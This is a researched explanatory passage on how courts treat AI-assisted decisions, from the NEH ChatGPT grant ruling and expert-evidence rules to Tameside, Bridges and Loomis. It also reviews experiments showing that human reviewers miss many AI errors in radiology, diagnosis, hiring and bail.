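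McMahon treated these rationales as showing why ChatGPT had classified each grant as it did. They are weak evidence of that, because a language model's explanation may not match what produced its answer. But they are much stronger evidence of the government's reasons, because Fox adopted them and defended some under oath. He testified that the Colfax documentary counted as DEI because it focused on "a singular race", and that he had done nothing to ensure that ChatGPT's idea of DEI would not discriminate by race.

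The ruling doesn't make it unlawful for an agency to use ChatGPT. An employee who sorted the grants by hand using the same criteria would have created the same legal problem. The ruling's main point about AI is that the government is responsible for the outputs it adopts. The government's lawyers had argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing, but Fox had chosen the tool, written the prompt and used the answers. The lack of any real review helped to show that DOGE had adopted the answers wholesale, but the government would also have been responsible for them if a reviewer had read each one carefully and agreed with it.

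The judge did not decide the plaintiffs' claim that ending the grants in bulk, without considering them individually, was arbitrary. That claim would have tested the quality of the analysis most directly, because the *State Farm* standard would have required the court to ask whether the government had examined the relevant data and explained its decision. But Supreme Court orders in 2025 had raised doubts about whether this kind of court could hear such claims over grant terminations, and the plaintiffs were already entitled to the same relief on other grounds. The case therefore doesn't establish whether an agency may lawfully rely on short descriptions and an undefined yes-or-no question when it has the authority to decide and no forbidden motive.

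### The remedy and the appeal

The judge ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices and barred it from ending those grants again on the same or similar unlawful grounds. The order did not require immediate payment, and the NEH can still act against individual grants for lawful reasons.

The government appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, on 6 July 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, last updated on 27 August, records no stay of the ruling, but lists a 5 August order that set aside 2.5% of the grant money for possible lawyers' fees.

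The appeals court could overturn the ruling on jurisdictional grounds, without considering ChatGPT's answers or McDonald's signature. The government argued that the dispute was about contracts and belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the United States. McMahon disagreed because the plaintiffs relied on the Constitution and on limits Congress had set, and did not ask for damages.

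## What do courts ask about the analysis itself?

Some courts have to assess how a conclusion was reached, although Judge McMahon did not have to decide whether asking ChatGPT a yes-or-no question was a sensible way to choose grants. Judges who rule on expert evidence ask whether a method is reliable, and judges who review government decisions ask whether officials knew enough and gave reasons that make sense. Having a human approver helps to meet some of these tests but is irrelevant to others.

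### Expert evidence

The main American test for expert evidence comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two children with serious birth defects and their parents sued the maker of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, and eight well-qualified experts supported their claim that the drug could cause such defects. The U.S. Supreme Court told trial judges to examine an expert's method as well as the expert's credentials. A judge could consider whether anyone had tested the method, whether other scientists had reviewed it, how often it produced errors, what standards governed its use and whether the field generally accepted it. The case then went back to the appeals court, which excluded the experts' evidence.

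In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court added that a judge need not admit an opinion if only the expert's word connects it to the data, no matter how well known the expert is.

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the party offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) explains that a 2023 amendment added the "more likely than not" standard to the rule's text because many courts had been leaving reliability for the jury to weigh.

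Suppose the refused housing applicant sues, and a statistician from the screening company testifies that a score of 38 means the applicant would probably fall behind on the rent. The judge could ask whether the company had tested the score on tenants with vouchers, how often it was wrong about them, and whether the eviction record belonged to the applicant. Keller could not give this evidence, because a housing officer who approves refusals doesn't know how the model works.

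The rule applies only when a party offers the score as proof of what it predicts. If the association mentioned the score merely to explain why it had refused, it would not have to prove the score was reliable.

An expert can also put faulty AI output into their own evidence. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), Minnesota submitted a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation and AI, to defend its law against election deepfakes. Hancock used GPT-4o while drafting the declaration and signed it under penalty of perjury. It cited two nonexistent articles and gave the wrong authors for a third. Hancock stood by his conclusions, and the state asked to file a corrected version. Judge Provinzino wrote that signing under penalty of perjury is not "a mere formality". She refused the state's request and excluded the declaration because the false citations had destroyed Hancock's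 credibility with the court.

The judge excluded Hancock's declaration without finding that his conclusions were wrong, which left his analysis untested. She had reason to hold him to a high standard because he had signed the declaration, but signing it had not led him to check the references.

### Output without an expert

Rule 702 leaves a gap when a party offers an AI system's output without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules gives the example of facial recognition results from a witness who merely "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works. To close the gap, the Committee proposed a new Rule 707. According to Law360, the version it published in August 2025 would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated evidence" that would count as expert opinion if it came from a person, with an exception for basic scientific instruments.

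The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. According to *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (Williams, 2026), the Justice Department believed that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal addressed a speculative need. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

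The Committee's revised draft of May 2026 covers only AI. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests showing a low error rate.

The draft note that accompanies the rule is more useful than the rule itself because it lists what a judge should examine. The judge should check whether the training data represent the population in the case and whether someone, preferably independent of the developer, has validated the system in similar circumstances. The judge should also consider whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether the opposing party has enough information about how the process works. Among the dangers the note lists is "function creep", or using a system for a purpose its makers didn't intend, as the housing association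 did with its credit model.

The note also discusses an existing rule that lets a qualified person certify in writing that a record came from a particular electronic process, so that nobody has to testify to this in court. The Committee points out that such a certificate covers the record's authenticity but does not assure its reliability. Likewise, a log showing that the tool produced a score of 38 does not assure that the score is reliable.

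Under the draft, a person's approval of the output would not matter unless they could also explain the system, and good enough test results could occasionally replace the person. This is nearly the opposite of a human-in-the-loop requirement. The Committee still wants human experts where possible, partly because lawyers can't cross-examine a program.

Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. In May the Committee decided against publishing the revised draft for comment and planned to consult technology experts in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. According to Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026), the Committee opened its 15 October meeting in Boston with a panel on deepfakes. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*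 described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

### Reasons

Most decisions that use AI never come before a judge as expert evidence. When someone challenges a US federal agency's decision, the main test of its reasoning comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The road safety agency had dropped a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Manufacturers planned to fit mostly automatic belts that people could easily detach, so the agency said it was no longer confident the rule would improve safety. The Supreme Court held that the agency had acted arbitrarily because it had not considered requiring airbags alone.

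Under *State Farm*, an agency must examine the relevant data and explain a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. Courts also judge a decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time, so its lawyers can't replace a poor explanation with a better one later.

Courts can apply this test to the model behind a decision. In 1994 a federal appeals court in Washington reviewed the Environmental Protection Agency's decision to class a chemical used in polyurethane foam as a high-risk air pollutant. The agency had relied on a general model of how pollutants spread. The court rejected the result because the model bore no rational relationship to the chemical's known behaviour. A tool that compares voucher holders' earnings with a rent they don't pay has much the same defect.

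Judges do not often go that far. In another 1983 case, about nuclear waste storage, the Supreme Court told courts to be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. An agency that uses a novel AI model will probably ask for the same deference. It would be strange if courts scrutinized the least understood models the least. A court could avoid that result by first asking whether the agency had tested the model.

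Naming an approver adds nothing to an explanation under *State Farm*. It would help a great deal if an official understood the model's weaknesses and explained why it was still good enough for the task. Dooling goes further and argues that regulators breach their duty to give reasons even if they edit a machine's draft, because a busy person too easily accepts the draft's framing. Dooling accepts that cabinet secretaries don't have to write rules themselves, since a rule is the work of the whole agency. But Dooling criticises a DOGE plan to delete half of all federal regulations. The plan allowed lawyers only 30 minutes for each proposed or final rule.

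Courts cannot easily enforce Dooling's version of the duty. They read the published reasons, and the presumption of regularity usually stops them from asking who wrote them or how long anyone spent on them. An explanation drafted by a model could pass *State Farm* if it fits the data and covers the obvious alternatives, even if nobody at the agency has thought it through.

### Inquiries

English courts also look at what an official found out before deciding. In the leading case, *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council*, reported in 1977, a newly elected council decided to keep its selective grammar schools instead of carrying out an approved plan to replace them. It had little time to select pupils, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education minister concluded that the council was behaving unreasonably and ordered it to carry out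 the approved plan.

The House of Lords ruled against the minister. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to proceed, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could manage reasonably well without them. It made no difference that a responsible human being had made the decision and signed it.

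Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that when an AI system materially influences an official's decision, this duty of reasonable inquiry should extend beyond the facts of the case to whether the system is suitable and reliable. How much the official must find out depends on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the system. Huq sees a need for this because the UK GDPR's special safeguards for automated decisions do not apply once human involvement is meaningful, the standard in Article 22A.

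Applying Huq's argument would reveal a failure that an officer would miss even by reading the file carefully. The officer could check the applicant's payslips, references and voucher and still not know that the tool predicts missed payments on debts of every kind. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* similarly warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they cannot explain where the key inputs came from or how good they are.

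The duty is easy to meet, however. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), distant relatives of Richard III challenged the handling of plans to rebury the king in Leicester. The court said that the public authority decides what to investigate and how far, and that a judge should not intervene merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. The authority breaches the duty only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with what it had found out. English lawyers call this the *Wednesbury* standard.

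Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this is enough. According to Huq, Craig argues that the duty should be more demanding when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests that courts review decisions more closely where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing standard is sufficient, because what an official needs to know to decide rationally depends on the circumstances. If the official relies heavily on an AI recommendation, the system's reliability may become central, and a court could then require more extensive inquiries without lowering its threshold for intervening.

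*The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) gives Huq some support. A recent case suggests that the Home Secretary has a more demanding duty of inquiry in certain decisions to detain migrants than lawyers had thought. This indicates that the duty can become stricter when more is at stake.

The choice between Craig's and Huq's approaches matters most when an authority has done a little checking. If a council bought a scoring tool and asked nothing about its accuracy, it could lose under either approach. Suppose instead that the council read the vendor's summary, which reported 90% accuracy on a national sample, but did not test the tool on its own tenants' cases. A judge applying the ordinary standard could think a local test sensible and still uphold the decision. Under Craig's approach, a judge could decide whether the check was good enough for a decision about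 someone's home. The existing test is flexible, as Huq says, but it leaves the authority to decide how thorough its own checks must be.

On Huq's account, human review reduces how much the authority must learn about the tool, but only to the extent that the reviewer relies on other evidence. An officer who treats the score as a minor factor and has good independent grounds needs to know less about the tool than one who usually follows the score.

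### When a human check was not enough

Courts can also examine an authority's data under the public sector equality duty, which *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* pairs with *Tameside*. The duty requires British public bodies to give proper thought to eliminating discrimination. The best-known British case about a human check on an AI system was decided on that duty.

South Wales Police used cameras and facial recognition software to compare passers-by with a watchlist. When the software reported a possible match, an officer looked at both images before anyone approached the person. Edward Bridges, whose face the cameras had probably scanned in Cardiff, argued that the police had never properly considered whether the software worked worse for women and ethnic minorities. The lower court rejected this argument, partly because an officer checked each match.

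In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the police had to take reasonable steps beforehand to find out whether their facial recognition system might be biased, and that a person checking matches one at a time could not do this for them. The judges added that people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying faces. The manufacturer had refused to disclose its training data for commercial reasons. The court found this understandable but held that the police still had to meet their duty.

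The figures from the trial show why individual checks were not enough. Over about a year, the software produced 290 alerts, of which 82 were correct. Of the alerts for women, 82% were false, compared with 66% for men. The police said many of the false alerts for women were matches to two faces on the watchlist. An officer could have spotted every false alert without learning whether that explanation was right. To measure bias, the police would also have needed to know who had walked past without triggering an alert, but the system automatically deleted those people's images.

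The Court of Appeal ruled against the police on this part of the case because they had not tried to find out whether the software was biased. The court did not find that it was.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the problem was that teachers could not check their scores. The school district rated them with a statistical system that compared their pupils' test results with expected progress. In 2012 it set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers the system rated ineffective. The software company treated its code as a trade secret. The teachers' expert had limited access to the code but could not reproduce the scores, and the district did not check them.

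The US Constitution requires a government employer to give people a fair chance to contest the loss of a job in which they have a legal interest. School officials decided to end contracts, and teachers could have a hearing, but a hearing did little to help a teacher who had no way to show that the score was wrong. Each score also depended on the others, so a mistake about one teacher could change another teacher's result. The district would not correct a single score because it would have had to rerun the whole analysis.

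The judge refused to dismiss the teachers' claim of unfair procedure. But he rejected their separate claim that using the scores was irrational, because the constitutional standard for rationality is so low that even a crude measure can meet it. The case settled later that year without a trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

### When human discretion saved the decision

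A year earlier, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had considered another secret score under the same constitutional guarantee and reached a different result. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, charges connected with a drive-by shooting. Before sentencing, the judge received a report from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rated Loomis a high risk for reoffending. The judge mentioned the rating and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision. Loomis complained that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the company would not reveal how it was calculated.

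In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the court upheld the sentence. Loomis could check the answers and criminal records behind the score, though he could not see how the tool weighed them. More importantly, the sentencing judge had discretion to disagree with the score and had other reasons for the sentence, including Loomis's record and the shooting. The judge had also said the sentence would have been the same without the score.

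The court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to explain the other factors that support the sentence. It also required reports that contain a score to warn that the method is secret, that the score describes groups rather than the individual, and that some studies have raised concerns about how such tools classify minority offenders. The warnings also had to disclose that nobody had yet completed a study to validate the tool on Wisconsin's population.

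The court in *Loomis* knew that the tool lacked local validation, but left the problem to the discretion of each sentencing judge. In *Bridges*, the police could not rely on an officer's judgment instead of investigating the software. One reason for the difference is that the equality duty required the police to investigate, while Loomis had to show that the use of the score had made his sentencing unfair.

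Canadian courts have relied even more directly on a human decision-maker. Since 2018, visa officers have used Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that displays many applications together and helps officers write refusal notes. Canada's immigration department maintains that Chinook neither uses AI nor makes decisions, but applicants have argued that it encourages officers to refuse people in bulk without reading their evidence.

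In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an Iranian applicant who had been refused a work permit challenged the reliability of the Chinook tool. The Federal Court judge accepted that AI had assembled some of the input but called its use "irrelevant", because an officer had made the decision and the court could review whether that decision was fair and reasonable. Other Federal Court judges have wanted evidence that the tool affected how the officer handled the particular case. Applicants will rarely have this evidence, because the permanent file normally contains the officer's notes but no record of what the officer opened.

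The Canadian approach makes sense if the reasons reveal the mistake. Suppose an officer writes that an applicant has no savings, but the file contains bank statements showing $40,000. A judge can set the refusal aside without knowing anything about Chinook. If the officer's notes contain only a standard sentence about weak family ties, the judge may struggle to tell whether the officer weighed the evidence or accepted suggested wording. Canadian courts also let visa officers give short reasons because the officers handle so many applications, which makes this kind of error harder to find.

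### When does an approver shield the analysis?

When a court treats the output as one of several things the approver considered, it can uphold the decision on the other grounds without examining the output. This happened in Loomis's case, where the judge could also cite his criminal record and the shooting. The Houston district also had other information about its teachers, such as classroom observations, but its retention goal closely tied low scores to dismissal. The more an organisation commits in advance to following a score, the harder it is to defend the result as someone's independent judgment.

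A human approver gives much less protection when the law requires knowledge of the system itself. The police needed to know about bias in their software, and a party offering expert evidence must show that the method works. An officer who inspects one case at a time can't provide either. If English courts adopt Huq's argument, officials who rely heavily on an AI tool will need some of this knowledge too.

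The burden of proof also matters. Under Rule 702, the party offering evidence must show that the evidence is reliable, so gaps in that party's knowledge count against it. Loomis and the Canadian applicants instead had to show that something had gone wrong, and secrecy about the tool or the officer's work counted against them. A named approver helps an organisation most in cases like theirs, because the challenger has to explain why the approver's judgment should not be enough.

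The refused housing applicant could use few of these tests. *State Farm* binds federal agencies, *Tameside* binds British public authorities, and the constitutional claim in Houston worked only against a public employer. Against a private landlord, the applicant would rely mainly on consumer and discrimination law. A discrimination claim could still lead a court to examine the analysis. If the applicant showed that the tool disproportionately excluded a protected group, the association would probably have to justify using it, no matter who had approved the refusal.

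*Loomis* also depends on the factual assumption that a judge who has read the warnings can give a doubtful score the right weight. The sentencing judge said the score had made no difference, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not test this by seeing what sentence the same judge would have chosen without the score.

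## How often do human reviewers catch an AI's errors?

Experimenters can make the comparison that the Wisconsin court could not, by having people judge similar cases with and without an AI's output. They can also plant errors in the output, so they know what a reviewer should reject. In most of these studies, people do better with an AI than without one, but they miss many of its mistakes, and the AI alone would often have done better than the two together.

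### What a reviewer adds and takes away

Whether a reviewer improves decisions depends on two rates. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches and corrects. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer reverses. If a share *e* of the outputs is wrong, review changes the share of correct decisions by *e* × *d* − (1 − *e*) × *f*.

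Suppose 10 of every 100 outputs are wrong, and a reviewer catches 40% of the errors but also reverses 5% of the correct outputs. The reviewer corrects 4 errors and introduces 4.5. If the system improves until only 4 outputs in 100 are wrong, and the reviewer's rates stay the same, the reviewer corrects 1.6 errors and introduces 4.8. A better AI therefore needs a more careful reviewer, or at least one who overrides it less often.

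Few experiments report both rates, but many report the accuracy of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reported the results as standardised differences, which divide the gap between two average scores by how much individual scores vary. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

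Within that average, the combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI at the task, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. One of the pooled studies used the same interface and equally accurate AI for different tasks. The AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, compared with 55% for people and 69% for the two together, so the reviewers introduced more errors than they corrected. The AI was also 73% accurate at identifying birds, but people reached 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to distrust the AI.

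That older analysis covered mostly AI that classifies or predicts. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update limited to generative AI, which draws on 420 papers and shares almost no studies with the first. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 measurements, because most researchers never tested the AI alone.

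AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the update, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage, so individual entries may be wrong. The studies also differ so much that neither average predicts what will happen in a particular office. But the same pattern appeared in two separate sets of studies, covering different technology, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of early systems.

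### Doctors shown wrong advice

Medicine has the most direct evidence on detection rates. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system but that the researchers had written themselves. The first 10 ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, gives the results by the radiologists' experience. The last column of the table combines these results over the 40 test cases.

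| Who rated the mammogram | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |
| The supposed AI, unreviewed | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Even the very experienced radiologists caught fewer than half of the errors, and their review improved the ratings by about one percentage point. The other two groups made the ratings worse, because they missed most of the errors and departed from about a fifth of the correct suggestions. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in hospitals, because no patient depended on the answers and a real system that got 30% of its ratings wrong would not stay in use for long.

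AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (July 2026) describes a newer study that used a commercial AI tool and its real mistakes. A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham had 10 mammogram readers examine 60 cases, first alone and then six weeks later with AI prompts marking suspicious areas. The cases included 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark. The readers typically caught 71% of those cancers when working alone and 39% when using the AI.

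The same readers handled false alarms better with the AI. On 14 healthy cases where the tool had marked something, they correctly cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it. Each prompt came with a suspicion score, and a low score may have reassured readers about a spot that had worried them before. The team concluded that makers of these tools should worry most about missed cancers, because readers can dismiss a false alarm but nothing alerts them when the tool misses a cancer.

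But readers don't always dismiss false alarms. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI help, but only 7 of 30 after the AI had wrongly flagged an aneurysm. Very experienced readers did not change their ratings. The size of the difference is uncertain because each group had so few readers, but its direction matches the Dratsch results.

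Written advice from a language model can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice on three cases. Those physicians chose the right diagnosis 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the group with unaltered advice.

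The lower figure averages the flawed cases with three unflawed ones. If the physicians did as well as the other group on the unflawed cases, they got only about 62% of the flawed ones right. They didn't have to look at the advice, but about 70% of participants looked at it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Sánchez reports median scores of 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. An auditor who counted only the disagreements in a log might mistake a reviewer's rejection of correct advice for independence or diligence.

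### Breast screening in practice

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from the MASAI trial in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI system sorted the mammograms by risk, sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

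Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. The rest were found between screening rounds or within two years. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women, and the radiologists using AI had 44% fewer readings to do. The trial mainly tested whether cancers missed at screening would become more common, and its designers had decided to accept a rate up to 20% higher. The observed rate was 12% lower, with plausible values ranging from 35% lower to 18% higher, so screening with AI passed the test.

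MASAI shows that a workflow can be safe and efficient, but it doesn't measure how often radiologists catch the AI's errors. It had no AI-only group and did not count the AI mistakes that radiologists corrected. Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to measuring this because it compared AI alone with AI plus one radiologist. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI plus one radiologist found 104% as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone found 98% as many. The radiologist may therefore have added some detections, but the margins of error overlap.

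Screening programmes elsewhere report similar gains. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites German data on 463,094 women, in which screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. The share of women who had to return for tests was almost the same. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 while false positives fell. Neither comparison was randomised, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the gain. Still, these results make it less likely that MASAI succeeded only because its radiologists knew they were in a trial.

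### Decisions about people

Reviewers can pass on an AI's bias without making any obvious mistake. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose among equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men for 16 jobs, with help from a simulated AI. Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one, but when the AI favoured a group, they tended to favour it too (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025). Even when the AI was severely biased, they followed its suggestions about 90% of the time, HR Dive reported.

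Each of those choices was defensible on its own, because any of the equally qualified candidates would have been a reasonable pick. The error existed only in the pattern across many choices, so reading each application more carefully would not have helped these participants much. The officers in *Bridges*, who checked one match at a time, faced the same problem.

Professional recruiters did better in a large field study than the volunteers did in a task for researchers. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, the recruiter saw a list of AI-recommended candidates and could check it or skip it before searching a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Kaya and Bogers measured whether qualified men and women had an equal chance of selection.

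The AI's own lists were the least fair by that measure. Lists were fairer when recruiters skipped the recommendations, and fairest when they checked the recommendations and then searched for more candidates. The Danish recruiters could find people the AI had left out, while participants in the American experiment could choose only from the candidates they were shown. The Danish system also hid names, photos and gender.

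The recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, partly based on the industry and how hard the job seemed, so some of the difference could come from the kinds of jobs. The study measured fairness, and Jobindex doesn't know which of the contacted candidates employers hired, so the results don't show whether the recruiters found better candidates.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. For 90% of the judges, overriding the algorithm produced worse results than following it would have, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of relevant information it did not have.

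*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly varied whether a judge received a risk assessment. The study found that the assessment did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, and that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge. The *Loomis* court's trust in judicial discretion looks reasonable given these results, but the other study makes it look optimistic. Both studies rely on statistical estimates because nobody can observe whether a person held in jail would have fled or offended if released.

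### Why reviewers miss errors

Anchoring is the most familiar explanation. Once people have seen an answer, they start from it and adjust too little. They do this with human advice too. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' diagnoses about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. But anchoring does not account for every error. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a randomised study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the mistakes made with AI. The rest had other causes, such as the difficulty of the scan.

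The Nottingham team also tracked readers' eye movements. When the AI had missed a cancer, readers looked at 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 when they read without AI, and spent slightly less time on each. Those changes are small beside the fall in detection from 71% to 39%, so the readers probably still looked at many of the cancers but, without a prompt, judged them harmless.

Reviewers also become less vigilant when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images that resembled X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. An officer whose tool is right 96 times in 100 similarly has few errors to find. Reliable tools can also lead people to put in less effort. Kaya and Bogers cite research by Dell'Acqua on "falling asleep at the wheel", in which experienced recruiters did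 better with a lower-quality AI and, when the AI was good, did worse than inexperienced colleagues.

Sometimes a reviewer pays full attention and still has nothing to check the output against. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. Keller was in this position and could not have found out whose eviction it was by studying the screen more closely.

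Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. In a study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed colonoscopies, some with AI that highlights growths and some without. Before the centres introduced the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of procedures. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the procedures they performed without it. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients could explain some of the drop. Patients examined with the AI may still have been better off, since in an earlier trial it raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. But doctors who find fewer growths unaided are also less able to notice the ones the AI misses.

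### Do explanations, training or judging first help?

Software companies often add explanations so that reviewers can see why the system produced its output. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, explanations made no significant difference, but in their 2026 update, people gained more from AI when its output came with explanations. The new result comes from comparing different experiments, and those with explanations may have differed in other ways too.

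An explanation can also raise average performance without helping anyone catch errors. If the AI is usually right, an explanation that makes people follow it more often will raise their scores, even though they accept more of its mistakes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations sometimes increase trust in incorrect recommendations. Explanations are most useful when they show the reviewer something they can check quickly. A rationale that named the eviction would have done this.

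All the physicians in the trial in Pakistan had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, but this training alone did not protect them from the AI's errors. The course may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. A course of that length would seem more than enough to satisfy a legal requirement for competent reviewers.

There is more evidence for warnings about particular cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training saw advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on three other AI models' ratings of the advice's accuracy. This group scored 7.6 percentage points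 higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half. The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. If the traffic light produced most of the improvement, the gain came largely from using other AI models to direct the physicians' attention to possible errors.

Asking people to judge before they see the AI's output is aimed at reducing anchoring. One of Colorado's draft rules would have rewarded this by letting a business rely on a judgment recorded before anyone saw the score. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an online experiment with 199 people, tested several ways to make users think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including having them decide before seeing it. As a group, these methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but users liked them less.

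ScreenTrustCAD used a stronger version of the idea. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's results, and if either they or the AI found something suspicious, the case went to a joint discussion. The AI's results therefore could not anchor the radiologists' readings, and either could catch a cancer the other missed.

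Independent judgments help because people and models make different mistakes. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses for some 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because many of their errors cancelled out. If a doctor sees the model's answer first, the doctor's errors become more like the model's, which reduces this benefit.

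Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer has drawbacks. They have to do the whole job themselves, which removes much of the time saving that justified buying the tool. They may also wrongly override the AI more often, because people can anchor on their own first answer as easily as on a machine's. The researchers in the GPT-4 trial suspected that some physicians had dismissed correct suggestions for this reason, but didn't test it. The Danish recruiters got their fairest lists by looking at the AI's candidates first and then searching for others, though having a separate source of candidates may have mattered more than the order.

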